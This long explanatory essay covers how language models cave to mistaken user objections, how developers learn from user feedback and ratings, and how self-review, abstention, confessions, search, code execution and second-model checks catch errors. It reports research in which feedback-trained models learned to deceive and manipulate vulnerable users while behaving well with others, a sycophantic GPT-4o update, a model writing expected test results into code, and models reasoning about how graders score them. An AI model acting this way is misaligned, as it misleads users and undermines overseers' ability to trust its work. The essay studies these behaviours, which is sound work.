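Training or instructing models to stand their ground could reduce caving, but a model that ignores mistaken objections may also ignore correct ones. Tan, Chen and Lee (2025), in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, describe the task as a balance between being gullible and resisting valid corrections. They found GPT-4o, an older model, much too gullible. Under sustained misleading persuasion, it answered only 27.3% of questions correctly on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

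Lee tried to reduce caving with *activation steering*, which adds a fixed pattern of numbers to a model's internal state while it runs. Lee took the pattern from the average difference between cases in which the model kept a right answer and cases in which it caved. At one strength, steering made Qwen3-4B less likely to change its answers, whether right or wrong. Caving fell from 6.1% to zero, but the repair rate also fell, from 13.8% to 1.5%, and accuracy didn't change.

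The formula for selective users shows who would benefit from such a change. If steering or training multiplies both c and k by the same factor s, then

change in accuracy = s × [(1 − a)hc − afk]

Making the model firmer, with a smaller s, shrinks the effect of objections without changing its sign. This protects users whose objections do more harm than good, such as those who doubt everything, but the engineering students, whose objections are worth heeding, benefit less from objecting.

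A better solution would be to make the model firm only when its first answer was right, but that is nearly the same problem as knowing when it is wrong. Lee tested this by steering the model only when a classifier predicted that the first answer was right. A perfect classifier would have raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 6.9 points. The real one raised it by 0.4 at most, even though it was fairly good, ranking a right answer above a wrong one about 81% of the time.

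Instructing Qwen3-4B not to change its answer without a reason had no measurable effect. The model abandoned 7.3% of its right answers with the instruction and 7.9% without it, and its repair rate barely changed. Lee tested the instruction only with the 96-token limit.

Firmness and openness may not have to trade off so directly. Lee trained another classifier on Qwen3-4B's internal states to distinguish the wrong answers it would keep from those it would correct. With short replies, the classifier could also partly predict which right answers the model would abandon, so a single tendency to change its answer might govern both. With full replies it couldn't, and results for two other models were similar. A model that has room to work through the question may change its answer because of what it finds, and not just because someone objected. But Lee steered Qwen3-4B only when it answered without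 reasoning, so it is unknown whether making the model firmer would prevent as many corrections if it could reason first.

This is also why a low caving rate alone doesn't prove a model is good. Qwen3.5-35B kept more than 80% of its right answers when given wrong arguments, but Nikeghbal and colleagues didn't test whether a good argument could get it to give up a wrong one.

### What developers ask of a challenged model

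OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that sets out how its models should behave. Under the February 2025 version, the assistant should not say yes to everything and may politely push back when a request conflicts with its principles or the user's interests. The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a grown up mode* quotes the aim that the model should act as "a firm sounding board" rather than a sponge that hands out praise. OpenAI's own summary lists these rules under "Seek the truth together", along with the principles that models should be objective by default and help users reach their own decisions.

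These norms favour standing firm over flattering the user, but a user who disputes a date isn't asking for praise or for anything against their interests. When a user challenges a fact, objectivity would mean weighing their reason and keeping the answer if they give none. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI also promises never to use its hidden instructions in ChatGPT to compromise objectivity on purpose. That rules out deliberate bias, but giving in to a user seems to be mostly a side effect of training.

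OpenAI has published scores for how well its models comply with its Model Spec. It reports that among earlier models, those that reason before answering complied distinctly better than those that don't, and that later GPT-5 models cluster in the mid-to-high 80s. The scores cover everything in the Model Spec that concerns text conversations, so a model could score well overall and still often abandon right answers when users object.

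Anthropic approaches the matter through honesty in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character and values the company wants its model to have. Claude should not tell even white lies, such as claiming to love a disappointing gift, according to a passage the blogger thezvi quotes in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*. Honesty isn't one of the document's absolute rules, but Anthropic wants it to work almost like one.

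A ban on white lies forbids a model from caving to please a user, and also from writing "You're right" to please them and then repeating its original answer. In the second case, the opening is false even though the answer is correct. An honest model would say that it has checked again and still gets the same result, or that it isn't sure. But honesty concerns what a model says about its own view, so a model that believes a misleading argument can repeat the error in good faith.

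## What happens to a correction after the conversation

Suppose a chatbot tells a user that a museum is open on Mondays, the user says it is closed, and the model accepts the correction. The model can use that correction for the rest of the chat. In a new chat, it may give the old answer again, to that user and to everyone else who asks.

Many chatbots also have a memory, which stores notes about the user and adds them to later chats. Memory works well for facts about the person, such as which laptop they own. It is less useful for facts about the world, because a stored correction helps only one account, and a mistaken correction lasts as long as a right one. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that memory sometimes makes sycophancy worse, though OpenAI had no evidence that it does so broadly.

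The model changes only if the developer collects the exchange and trains on it. According to *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026), developers typically discard what users reveal in their follow-up messages. When a developer does use a correction, the benefit comes with a later version of the model, and people who already received the wrong answer don't hear about the correction.

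### Private and public corrections

When one person finds an error on a public website or in a newspaper, other readers can benefit. A reader who finds a wrong date on Wikipedia can change it, and the next reader sees the new date. On Stack Overflow, a public site for programming questions, other programmers can comment on a faulty answer, vote it down or post a better one. Newspapers print corrections and add notes to online articles.

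Suppose 1,000 people, one after another, come across the same false claim, and each has a one-in-five chance of noticing the error. In private chats, about 800 of them will believe the claim, whatever the other 200 do. If the claim is on a public page and the first person to notice the error corrects it, an average of only four people will believe it first. Most readers don't edit, but even if only one in a hundred of those who notice makes the change, about 350 people will believe the claim on average, which is less than half as many as in the private chats.

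This calculation assumes that the correction is right, stays up and reaches every later reader. Many people who read a newspaper article never see its correction, and a Wikipedia editor can replace a right date with a wrong one. Other people can see and reverse that edit, but when a model accepts a mistaken objection in a private chat, nobody else is there to disagree.

Questions have been moving from public sites to private chats. *Large Language Models Reduce Public Knowledge Sharing on Online Q&A Platforms* (Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compared Stack Overflow with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less helpful. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by 25% relative to those sites. Experienced users cut back about as much as beginners, and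 users' ratings of post quality didn't change significantly, so the decline wasn't limited to simple or duplicate questions.

When a programmer asks a question in a private chat instead of in public, any corrections stay in that chat. Other programmers can't find them through a search engine, and model developers have less public material for training later models.

### How ratings enter training

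In its account of ChatGPT updates, OpenAI describes how user ratings can influence a model. During reinforcement learning, the model writes several replies to a prompt, and reward signals score them. Training then makes high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The signals cover whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec, and whether users like it. OpenAI chooses how much weight each signal gets.

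Ratings can matter a second time, just before a model is released. In an A/B test, OpenAI gives the new model to a small number of users and compares their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between pairs of answers, and usage with those of people who have the current model. OpenAI is more likely to release a model that users like.

A thumbs-down lowers the score of a whole answer without identifying the false sentence or supplying the true one. A written correction can do both, but a developer first has to find it among other follow-ups, such as new questions, changes of mind and mistaken complaints.

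### Test sets made from flagged errors

Developers can also use complaints to decide what to test. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a test built from de-identified ChatGPT conversations that users had flagged as containing factual errors. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's on this test, but that its responses contained an error only 3% less often. The two figures differ because GPT-5.5 made more claims per response.

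Longer answers can offset much of an improvement in accuracy. Suppose the share of false claims falls by 23%, from 5% to 3.85%, while the number of claims per answer rises from 20 to 25. If errors are independent, the share of answers with at least one error falls only from 64.2% to 62.5%. The average number of errors per answer falls from 1.0 to 0.96, and the user has five more claims to check.

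OpenAI used a similar test in August, described in *GPT-5.6* (2026). A grading model with web access looked for factual errors in new responses to three sets of prompts: conversations that users had flagged, ChatGPT prompts that call for many facts, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. GPT-5.6 Sol's error rates were roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's on all three sets. For the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna, the reduction was over 60% on the medical, legal and financial questions and roughly 30% on the other two sets. OpenAI chose prompts likely to cause errors, so the scores don't show how often ChatGPT is wrong in ordinary use.

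The blogger thezvi points out in *GPT 5.5* that a test built from earlier models' failures should give any new model a small edge. Suppose two models each get 100 out of 1,000 questions wrong, but share only 50 of those errors. On a test made up of the older model's 100 errors, the newer one would get half right, although the two are equally accurate overall.

The August results suggest that this advantage is small. Both GPT-5.6 models improved about as much on the fact-heavy prompts, which OpenAI didn't choose based on user complaints, as on the flagged conversations.

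A more serious limitation is that a conversation enters the flagged set only if someone noticed an error in it. The grading model can find other errors in the new responses, including ones users would miss. But if a model gets a fact wrong and no user has flagged the error, the set may contain no question that would reveal it.

### Training on what users write

Early attempts to learn from chat logs mostly used praise and complaints as labels for good and bad replies. In 2024, Don-Yehiya and colleagues trained three small models on 8,448 replies that users had approved of. A human annotator preferred the trained versions to the originals in 69% to 81.5% of comparisons. The originals hadn't been trained to chat, so training on replies that nobody had praised might also have improved them.

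Liu and colleagues tested whether the content of a complaint also helps. They used GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model than most of those in the logs, to rewrite replies that had drawn complaints. They gave the model only the user's request in one version of the test, and added the original reply and the complaint in the other.

On the LMSYS chats, the version that used the complaint won only 48% of comparisons when the judge was given the complaint, and 19% when it was given only the original request. The 19% is partly expected, because a user who complains often adds a requirement that wasn't in the request. The 48% may also be too low, since model judges often fail to recognize repaired answers.

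Liu and colleagues then trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on 20,000 of the new replies at a time. They tested the models on MT-Bench, which has 80 short two-part questions, and WildBench, which has longer, more complex requests from real users. GPT-4 scored the answers. The table shows the results for training data from WildChat.

| Training data | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, WildBench |
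|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Fresh answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| Fresh answers to requests that drew complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Answers rewritten using the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Of the three training methods, the one that used the complaints did best on the short questions but worst on the long ones. On WildBench, Vicuna scored lower than it had before the training. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests are already clear, and that training a model to guess at unspoken wishes may make it follow clear instructions less closely. Much of the improvement over the untrained models seems to have come from copying GPT-4o-mini, since Mistral improved a lot when trained on fresh answers to random requests.

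Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) had more success in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*. They had Llama-3.1-8B revise its own replies in response to WildChat users' follow-up messages, then trained it to prefer the revisions to the originals. To evaluate the model, they had OpenAI's o3 compare its replies with ChatGPT's original replies to users whose conversations they had held back from training.

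| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Wins against ChatGPT's original replies | AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 32.5% | 20.9% |
| Trained on replies rewritten from scratch | 46.3% | 34.7% |
| Trained on replies rewritten using the feedback | 52.0% | 35.2% |

The middle row shows how much the model improved without seeing users' objections. This improvement accounts for about 70% of the gain in the first column and nearly all of it in the second. What users wrote helped further on conversations like their own, where their particular preferences matter more.

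Some follow-ups were harmful, and others contradicted the user's earlier request. Jin and colleagues used a reward model, which scores replies, to discard revisions that seemed worse than the original, and they also removed other poor examples. This filtering raised the gains from 2.5 to 23.4 points on the user-based test and from 3.3 to 17.7 on standard tests. But a reward model may fail to recognize good repairs, as other model judges do, and discard them.

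They also tested feedback on mathematical errors, using simulated users. The researchers took 10,000 wrong solutions in which people had marked the faulty steps. The simulated user then wrote messages such as "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error", without giving the right answer. Training on the resulting revisions raised average accuracy on four reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8%. This shows that a model can learn from being told where it went wrong. But the simulated users commented only on wrong solutions, with the errors already marked for them, so the experiment doesn't test whether users can find errors, which is where real users most often fail.

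### Learning from hindsight

Kleine Buening and colleagues developed a method that doesn't need a new reply. They show the model the conversation a second time with the user's next message added, and calculate how likely it would have been to write each piece of its original reply had it seen that message first. The score for the i-th piece is

A = log [ P(piece i, given the chat and the user's next message) / P(piece i, given the chat alone) ]

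with both probabilities also taking account of the earlier pieces of the reply. Training makes pieces with a positive score more likely and pieces with a negative score less likely.

In one of their examples, a user asks whether water is wet and requests a yes-or-no answer. The model writes "YES, water is wet", and the user complains that they wanted only yes or no. Suppose the model had a 60% chance of continuing after "YES" before seeing the complaint, and a 6% chance after seeing it. The score for continuing is then log(0.06/0.6), or about −2.3, so training makes the model more likely to stop after one word.

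The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on about 14,000 WildChat conversations with signs of feedback, and its scores rose by 0.8 to 2.6 points on five measures. With the same number of randomly chosen conversations, the changes ranged from a loss of 0.6 points to a gain of 1.4. On MMLU-Pro, the measure that depends most on knowledge, the score rose from 62.5 to 63.3 with the selected conversations and fell to 62.4 with the random ones. The method therefore had only a small effect, if any, on how much the model knew. The other measures mostly test instruction following, writing, maths and coding.

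This method trains the model on its own reaction to the user, so it could also make caving permanent. If a user insists that the capital of Australia is Sydney and the model accepts this, it gives "Canberra" a lower probability after reading the objection, and that answer gets a negative score. Training on that score would make the right answer less likely even for people who never argued with the model. Kleine Buening and colleagues don't test this case, but they warn that the method can't by itself distinguish well-meant feedback from attempts to steer a model towards unsafe behaviour.

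A determined user might be able to change a model with few messages. When the researchers trained a small model on messages from a simulated user who liked short, casual replies, a judge preferred its new replies to the old ones more than 85% of the time after 50 interactions. When they reversed the user's preferences, the model soon reversed its style. Such quick adaptation is desirable in a model that serves one person, but if everyone shared the model, one user's mistakes and tastes would affect other people's answers unless the developer filtered or averaged the feedback.

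### Errors that nobody penalises

All these methods penalise an error only if a user reacts to it. Thanks from a user who believed the error can count in the answer's favour, and so can a change of subject. Kleine Buening and colleagues found that unrelated follow-ups usually produced scores close to zero but occasionally weakly positive ones, so an unchallenged error can receive a small reward.

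Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong. Users notice half of the obvious errors and 5% of the subtle ones, and complain about every error they notice. The developer trains the model to draw fewer complaints. The table compares two possible results.

| | Obvious errors | Subtle errors | All errors | Complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80 | 20 | 100 | 41 |
| The model makes fewer obvious errors | 20 | 20 | 40 | 11 |
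| The model swaps obvious errors for subtle ones | 20 | 80 | 100 | 14 |

Complaints fall by 73% in the first case and by 66% in the second. A developer who looked only at complaints would be pleased with both, although one model became much more accurate and the other did not improve.

The number of complaints can even fall while the model gets worse. Let w₁ be the share of obvious errors that users notice and w₂ the share of subtle ones. Replacing one obvious error with n subtle ones reduces complaints as long as

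n < w₁ / w₂

With these numbers, the limit is 10. A model could replace each obvious error with nine subtle ones and still draw fewer complaints.

Training a model to avoid complaints can also make it less likely to reply "I don't know." If users complain about 30% of those replies but only 5% of plausible invented answers, a model trained only to avoid complaints will learn to invent answers.

Real training also uses other reward signals, and one for correctness would work against such a swap. The swap would also require that the model find it easier to make an error look convincing than to remove it. Two studies from 2024 suggest that this can happen. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues trained models with human feedback and then had people judge the answers in limited time. Training made the models better at convincing people that their answers were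 right, but not at answering correctly. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on questions about long passages and by 18.3% on programming tasks.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and colleagues (2024) trained models to get good ratings from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate and deceive users who rewarded it. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to recognise them and behaved well with everyone else, so a developer who inspected a random sample of conversations might see little wrong.

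Both studies used models that are now old. Williams and colleagues also simulated their users and rewarded approval more directly than a careful developer would. The evidence shows that training can cause this problem, but not to what extent current chatbots have it.

Jin and colleagues also tried to learn from users who don't give feedback. Their system generated 64 candidate replies to a request, and a reward model chose the best and worst using a description of the user taken from earlier chats. This brings silent users into the training data, but it replaces their judgment with the reward model's prediction of what they would like, so a subtle error that the reward model misses still goes unpenalised.

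### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case in a widely used product is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released it over 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI, the updated model was noticeably more sycophantic, flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse.

By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as it should. The company changed the model's hidden instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

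The GPT‑4o update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI thought the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Ratings sometimes favour more agreeable replies, so they probably added to the sycophancy. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback."

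OpenAI's checks before release didn't stop a sycophantic model from going out. The standard test results looked good and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model, but none of the tests used to decide on release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results from users and later called this "the wrong call."

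The A/B test was a weak safeguard against this fault because it relied partly on the same kind of ratings as the new reward signal. Users' preference for agreeable answers would raise the model's scores in both.

The update shows that users' approval can rise while a model gets worse in a way its developer considers serious. OpenAI didn't report whether the updated model made more factual errors, so this isn't a direct example of a model replacing obvious errors with subtle ones. OpenAI also identified the thumbs signal as only one likely contributor, and never published a comparison with a version trained without it.

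Afterwards, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to block launches over behaviour problems even when A/B tests looked good. It also said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Measuring satisfaction over a longer period may help with flattery, which can become tiresome, and with bad advice whose results appear later, but it would do less for errors the user never discovers, such as a wrong date.

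### What complaints find that tests miss

The strongest argument for collecting feedback is that developers can test only for the problems they think of. OpenAI makes this point about the GPT-4o update. Its tests missed the problem, but the company recognised it within two days of completing the release, while monitoring usage and internal signals that included user feedback. OpenAI doesn't separate these signals, so it is unclear how much user feedback helped.

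Scale also helps, because a developer can learn that an error exists even if only a few users notice it. Suppose a model makes a particular error once in 10,000 answers. A test of 1,000 answers would miss it about 90% of the time. A service that gives ten million answers a day would make the error about 1,000 times, and if only 1% of the affected users reported it, the developer would get about ten reports a day.

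The developer still has to find those ten reports. If users also complain about 2% of right answers, a service of that size could receive nearly 200,000 mistaken complaints a day. Grouping complaints by subject would help, because the ten reports would all be about the same claim. But mistaken complaints can cluster too, especially around popular misconceptions, so someone has to check whether the model's answer was right.

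In OpenAI's tests on flagged conversations, users' complaints determine which conversations are included, but a grading model searches the web to check whether the new answers are correct. A model can't improve its score just by sounding more convincing to users, although its answers might still mislead the grading model. Using ratings directly as a reward leaves out that check, so a convincing false answer can get the same thumbs-up as a true one.

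## Checks that do not depend on the user

The grading model that OpenAI runs on flagged conversations finds errors without a user's help, but only in tests. Developers can add similar checks before an answer reaches the user. They can have the model review its own answer, decline to give one, search for sources or run code, or have a second model read the draft. These checks catch different errors, and most also lose some correct answers.

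### Asking the model to look again

The simplest check is to ask the model to review its own answer and try again. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that this made the models of the time less accurate. GPT-4 solved 95.5% of a sample of school maths problems at first, 91.5% after one review and 89.0% after two. On multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, one review lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to 38.1%.

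Reviews did raise accuracy when the researchers used the answer key to stop as soon as the model was right. GPT-3.5's maths score then rose from 75.9% to 84.3%, because the model never got to revise a right answer. Without the key, the models had to judge their own answers, and did so badly. Some gains in earlier work came from instructions that were in the review request but missing from the first prompt. When Huang and colleagues improved the first prompt for one writing test, the initial score rose from 53.0 to 81.8, and a review then lowered it to 75.1.

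Results for newer models are more mixed. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) had 29 open models review their answers. Accuracy fell for 20 of 28 models on yes-or-no questions about a passage, for 10 of 28 on school maths, and for 9 of 26 on puzzles about cause and correlation. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Having the models review their answers raised the pooled score on every test.

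An automatic review covers every answer, like objections from a user who doubts everything, so the break-even rule for empty objections applies. Here k is the share of right answers that the review changes to wrong ones. The table applies the rule to counts from Zhang (the two Llama rows) and from Stav and colleagues.

| Model and test | First-answer accuracy | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers lost | Accuracy after review | Break-even accuracy |
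|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, school maths | 17.4% | 35% | 19% | 43.0% | 65% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, questions on a passage | 89.3% | 35% | 5% | 88.2% | 87% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, logic conditions | 75.6% | 74% | 0% | 93.6% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, multiple-choice reasoning | 35.0% | 20% | 38% | 34.5% | 34% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, multiple-choice reasoning | 84.0% | 25% | 3% | 85.1% | 88% |
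| Gemini 2.5 Pro, expert questions | 34.2% | 16% | 27% | 35.4% | 37% |

Both Llama models repaired 35% of their errors. The larger one still lost accuracy, because it started with far more right answers to spoil.

Claude Haiku 4.5 did best on the logic task, where it had to set variables to true or false so that every condition in a list held. Finding a solution is hard, but checking one only means going through the list. Reviews removed an average of 66% of the errors on this task across the five models. Haiku lost more than a third of its right answers on the reasoning questions. The change on the logic task is the only statistically significant one in the Claude and Gemini rows.

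Zhang tried five wordings of the request on 11 models, using the questions about a passage, and every wording lowered average accuracy. A neutral request lowered it least, and forceful ones changed more right answers to wrong ones.

Skipping the review when the first answer looks safe can limit the errors that reviewing introduces. Zhang trained classifiers to decide from the first answer alone whether to skip it. On the passage questions, the classifier raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 80.8% to 86.0%, while reviewing every answer lowered it to 72.3%. But on the causal puzzles, a classifier left Qwen3-Coder-30B at 56.1%, while reviewing every answer would have given 83.7%. Zhang calls these results exploratory.

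### The same error in someone else's text

A model may be able to fix an error and still leave it in its own answer. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested this by planting the same error in two places. In one example, the user asks for 1 + 1 and adds that the answer is 3, and the model points out the mistake. When "The answer is 3" appears instead as the start of the model's own reply, the model simply ends its turn. Tsui measures the difference as a *self-correction blind spot*:

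blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

A model that fixes the error equally often in both places scores 0%, and one that never fixes it in its own reply scores 100%. The average for 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%, while Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, scored 41.4%.

Tsui warns that the 64.5% figure comes from planted errors, so it doesn't estimate how often models fail in ordinary use. In a separate test, Tsui took errors that models had made on their own and presented them as the user's. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Presenting the rest as the user's didn't help, perhaps because the models lacked the knowledge needed to catch them.

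The blind spot seems to come from training examples. People who write or choose example answers prefer polished ones, so most examples contain no "Wait" or "However" that might introduce a correction. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples that did contain corrections reduced its blind spot by 76%. Adding "Wait" after a planted error, without any training, reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. But every answer in the benchmark contained an error, so the result doesn't show how often "Wait" would make a model change a right answer.

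### What reasoning has changed

Developers train reasoning models with reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers. This also makes the written reasoning that led to those answers more likely, including any false starts the model went on to fix. The effect is large on planted errors. In Tsui's tests, Qwen3-32B recovered from 4.5% of them with reasoning turned off and 89.4% with it turned on.

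Little of this correction happens after the model reaches an answer. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined what eight reasoning models wrote after their first candidate answer to maths problems. More than 90% of these later passages only confirmed the answer, right or wrong, and usually fewer than 2% changed a wrong answer to a right one. This checking made up 16.8% to 47.8% of the text and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points.

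Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningFlow*, found more useful checks earlier in the working. A reasoning model flagged a recent step as possibly wrong and revisited it within the next few steps 19.1 times per problem, compared with 6.1 checks of the final answer. Corrected steps were more likely than the originals to be right and to contribute to a correct final answer. This resembles the pattern in Schegloff's recordings, where speakers mostly fixed their errors before finishing the sentence.

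However, a model's written reasoning doesn't show every correction. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan (2026) inserted arithmetic mistakes into models' reasoning. In some cases the mistake carried through all the remaining steps without a written correction, but the model still gave the right final answer. Lee and colleagues found that reasoning models don't use most of their faulty steps to reach the final answer. Software that stopped a model at the first visible error would therefore often do so needlessly.

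Noticing an error and fixing it are separate problems for models, as they are for users. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) tested four open models, none a specialised reasoning model, and attributed their failures mainly to not noticing errors while they worked. Even when shown where the error was, the models solved fewer than 40% of the problems.

### Declining to answer

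A model that can't fix an error can still avoid it by declining to answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains that models often guess instead because most tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Any guess that might be right therefore has a higher expected score than declining. Nine of the ten popular tests examined in the paper gave no credit for "I don't know".

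Suppose two models each know the answers to 700 of 1,000 questions. The first declines to answer the remaining 300 and scores 70% with no errors. The second guesses on those 300 and gets 60 right, so it ranks higher with 76%, despite making 240 errors.

Kalai and colleagues propose that each question state a confidence threshold t, and that the test deduct t / (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model with a probability p of being right can then expect

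p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

points from answering, which is more than zero only if p is greater than t. At a threshold of 50%, a wrong answer costs one point. The cautious model keeps its 700 points and the bold one drops to 520.

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for "I don't know" during reinforcement learning significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models.

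Declining to answer makes sense when a fact is rare in the training text. Kalai and colleagues argue that if a fifth of the birthdays in that text appear only once, a model that has completed only its first stage of training should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. They asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's own birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. Asking several times can expose a guess like this, but not a popular misconception that the model confidently repeats every time. A model that declines too readily is of little use, like the small one in Tran's trivia test that also withdrew most of its right answers.

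### Confessions

In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), researchers at OpenAI had GPT-5 Thinking follow its answer with a confession, a second text reporting whether it had followed its instructions. For example, a model asked for a working program might confess that it had written the expected test results into the code. During training, the confession was scored only on its honesty, and admitting a fault did not lower the answer's score. The model often admitted faults that its answer had hidden, and training improved this modestly.

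Confession is better suited to catching shortcuts than gaps in knowledge, because a model that believes a false date is correct has nothing to confess. It also needs a grader that can tell an honest confession from a dishonest one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on "metagaming", in which a model reasons in writing about how someone will grade or reward it. A model that reasons this way might tailor its confession to the grader.

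### Looking things up

A search can give a model information it lacks, which review cannot. Software finds passages that match the question and adds them to the conversation before the model answers. This helps most with recent events and obscure facts. In May 2026, Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* reported that such methods had begun to raise accuracy, though not to 100%.

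A passage on the right subject can do harm if it lacks the answer. Tran found that sentences of this kind made models abandon up to 70% of their right answers. Screening out passages that lacked the right answer reduced the damage, but that requires already knowing the answer. Screening without knowing it repaired few errors. Tran also cites work by Lathkar on questions that need several facts, where confirming one fact sometimes led to more confident wrong answers until the remaining evidence arrived.

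The source itself may be wrong, like the Wikipedia list that puts Venezuela ahead of Colombia for plant species. A model that searches can repeat such an error and attach a real link to it.

Kalai and colleagues add that when a search finds nothing useful, the model still has the same incentive to guess, and that searching may not help with miscalculations, such as miscounting letters. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one.

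### Running code

One line of code would count those letters correctly every time. Running a program also exposes crashes and wrong outputs even if nobody suspects them, and software can test some claims outside programming just as easily. *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026) describes a check that takes little computation and tests the explicit equations in a model's working while the model is still reasoning. It suggests training models to write more of their steps in a form software can check, even when the final answer doesn't need them.

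Software can test only what someone has put in a form it can run. An equation can be correct and still be the wrong one for the problem, and a program can pass every test and fail on a case nobody tested. The faulty query about Spanish-speaking countries, for example, would probably have run without an error. If a model writes both the program and the tests, it may misread the request the same way in both.

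Even when software detects errors reliably, the model still has to repair them. If the software finds 90% of the errors and the model repairs 40% of those, only 36% of all errors are corrected. For detected errors that the model fails to repair, the software can at least hold back the answer or mark it as doubtful.

### A second reader with the same blind spot

A second model reads the draft as someone else's text, and Tsui suggests this may avoid part of the self-correction blind spot. But if the second model has the same gap or error in its knowledge, it will approve the mistake, which is an example of *correlated failure*.

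Suppose two checkers each miss 20% of errors. The share that both miss is

P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed)

If their misses are independent, 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so 4% of errors slip through. If they miss exactly the same errors, the second factor is 1 and 20% slip through, as many as with one checker. Between these extremes, the share depends on the correlation r between their misses:

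share missed by both = 0.04 + 0.16r

If two checkers each miss 20% of errors and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both miss 12% of errors. Replacing the second with a checker that misses 40% of errors, but independently of the first, would reduce this to 8% (0.2 × 0.4). A crude check of a different kind, such as a program that looks up every case name in a legal database, can therefore catch more of the first model's missed errors than a second excellent model that resembles it.

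Language models resemble one another because they learn from much of the same text. The overlap is greatest when a model reviews its own work, because it is looking for errors that it tends to make itself. One sign of this is that Gemini 3 Flash had trouble recognising repairs that it couldn't make unaided. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also had Qwen3-8B choose between its own revisions, and it struggled to pick the one that had removed the error, although a stronger judge usually could.

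Taking a vote among several answers from one model has the same limit. In the 2023 experiments by Huang and colleagues, a version of GPT-3.5 solved 76.7% of the school maths problems with one answer, 82.5% with the most common of three answers and 88.2% with the most common of nine. If each answer had an independent 76.7% chance of being right, a vote among nine would have been right at least 96% of the time. The actual score was lower because the model kept getting certain problems wrong. Having copies of the model debate the problems solved 83.0% with nine answers, fewer than voting did with the same number.

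More checkers also mean more false alarms. Suppose two checkers each wrongly reject 5% of right answers, their mistakes are independent, and either one can block an answer. Of 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, they would stop 96 wrong answers and about 88 right ones. Blocking that many right answers is acceptable if a block only leads to a search or another attempt, but not if the user gets nothing.

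### The error rates that developers report

Developers measure how many errors remain, usually by having a second model check the answers. The table gives figures from OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2, as reported by Aigazine. The prompts imitated real ChatGPT conversations, and all three models reason before they answer.

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with at least one major error |
|---|---|---|
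| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

Fewer than 1 in 100 of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims were wrong, but about 1 in 17 of its responses still contained a major error. GPT-5.1 did worse than its predecessor on both measures. OpenAI has since released several newer models, and its relative figures for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 suggest further progress. Those figures come from other sets of prompts, so multiplying the rates in this table by them would not give valid current rates.

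A model with web access graded the responses, so these rates leave out any errors the grader missed. Claimer's *Public evidence library* cautions that such results also depend heavily on the choice of prompts and evaluation method.

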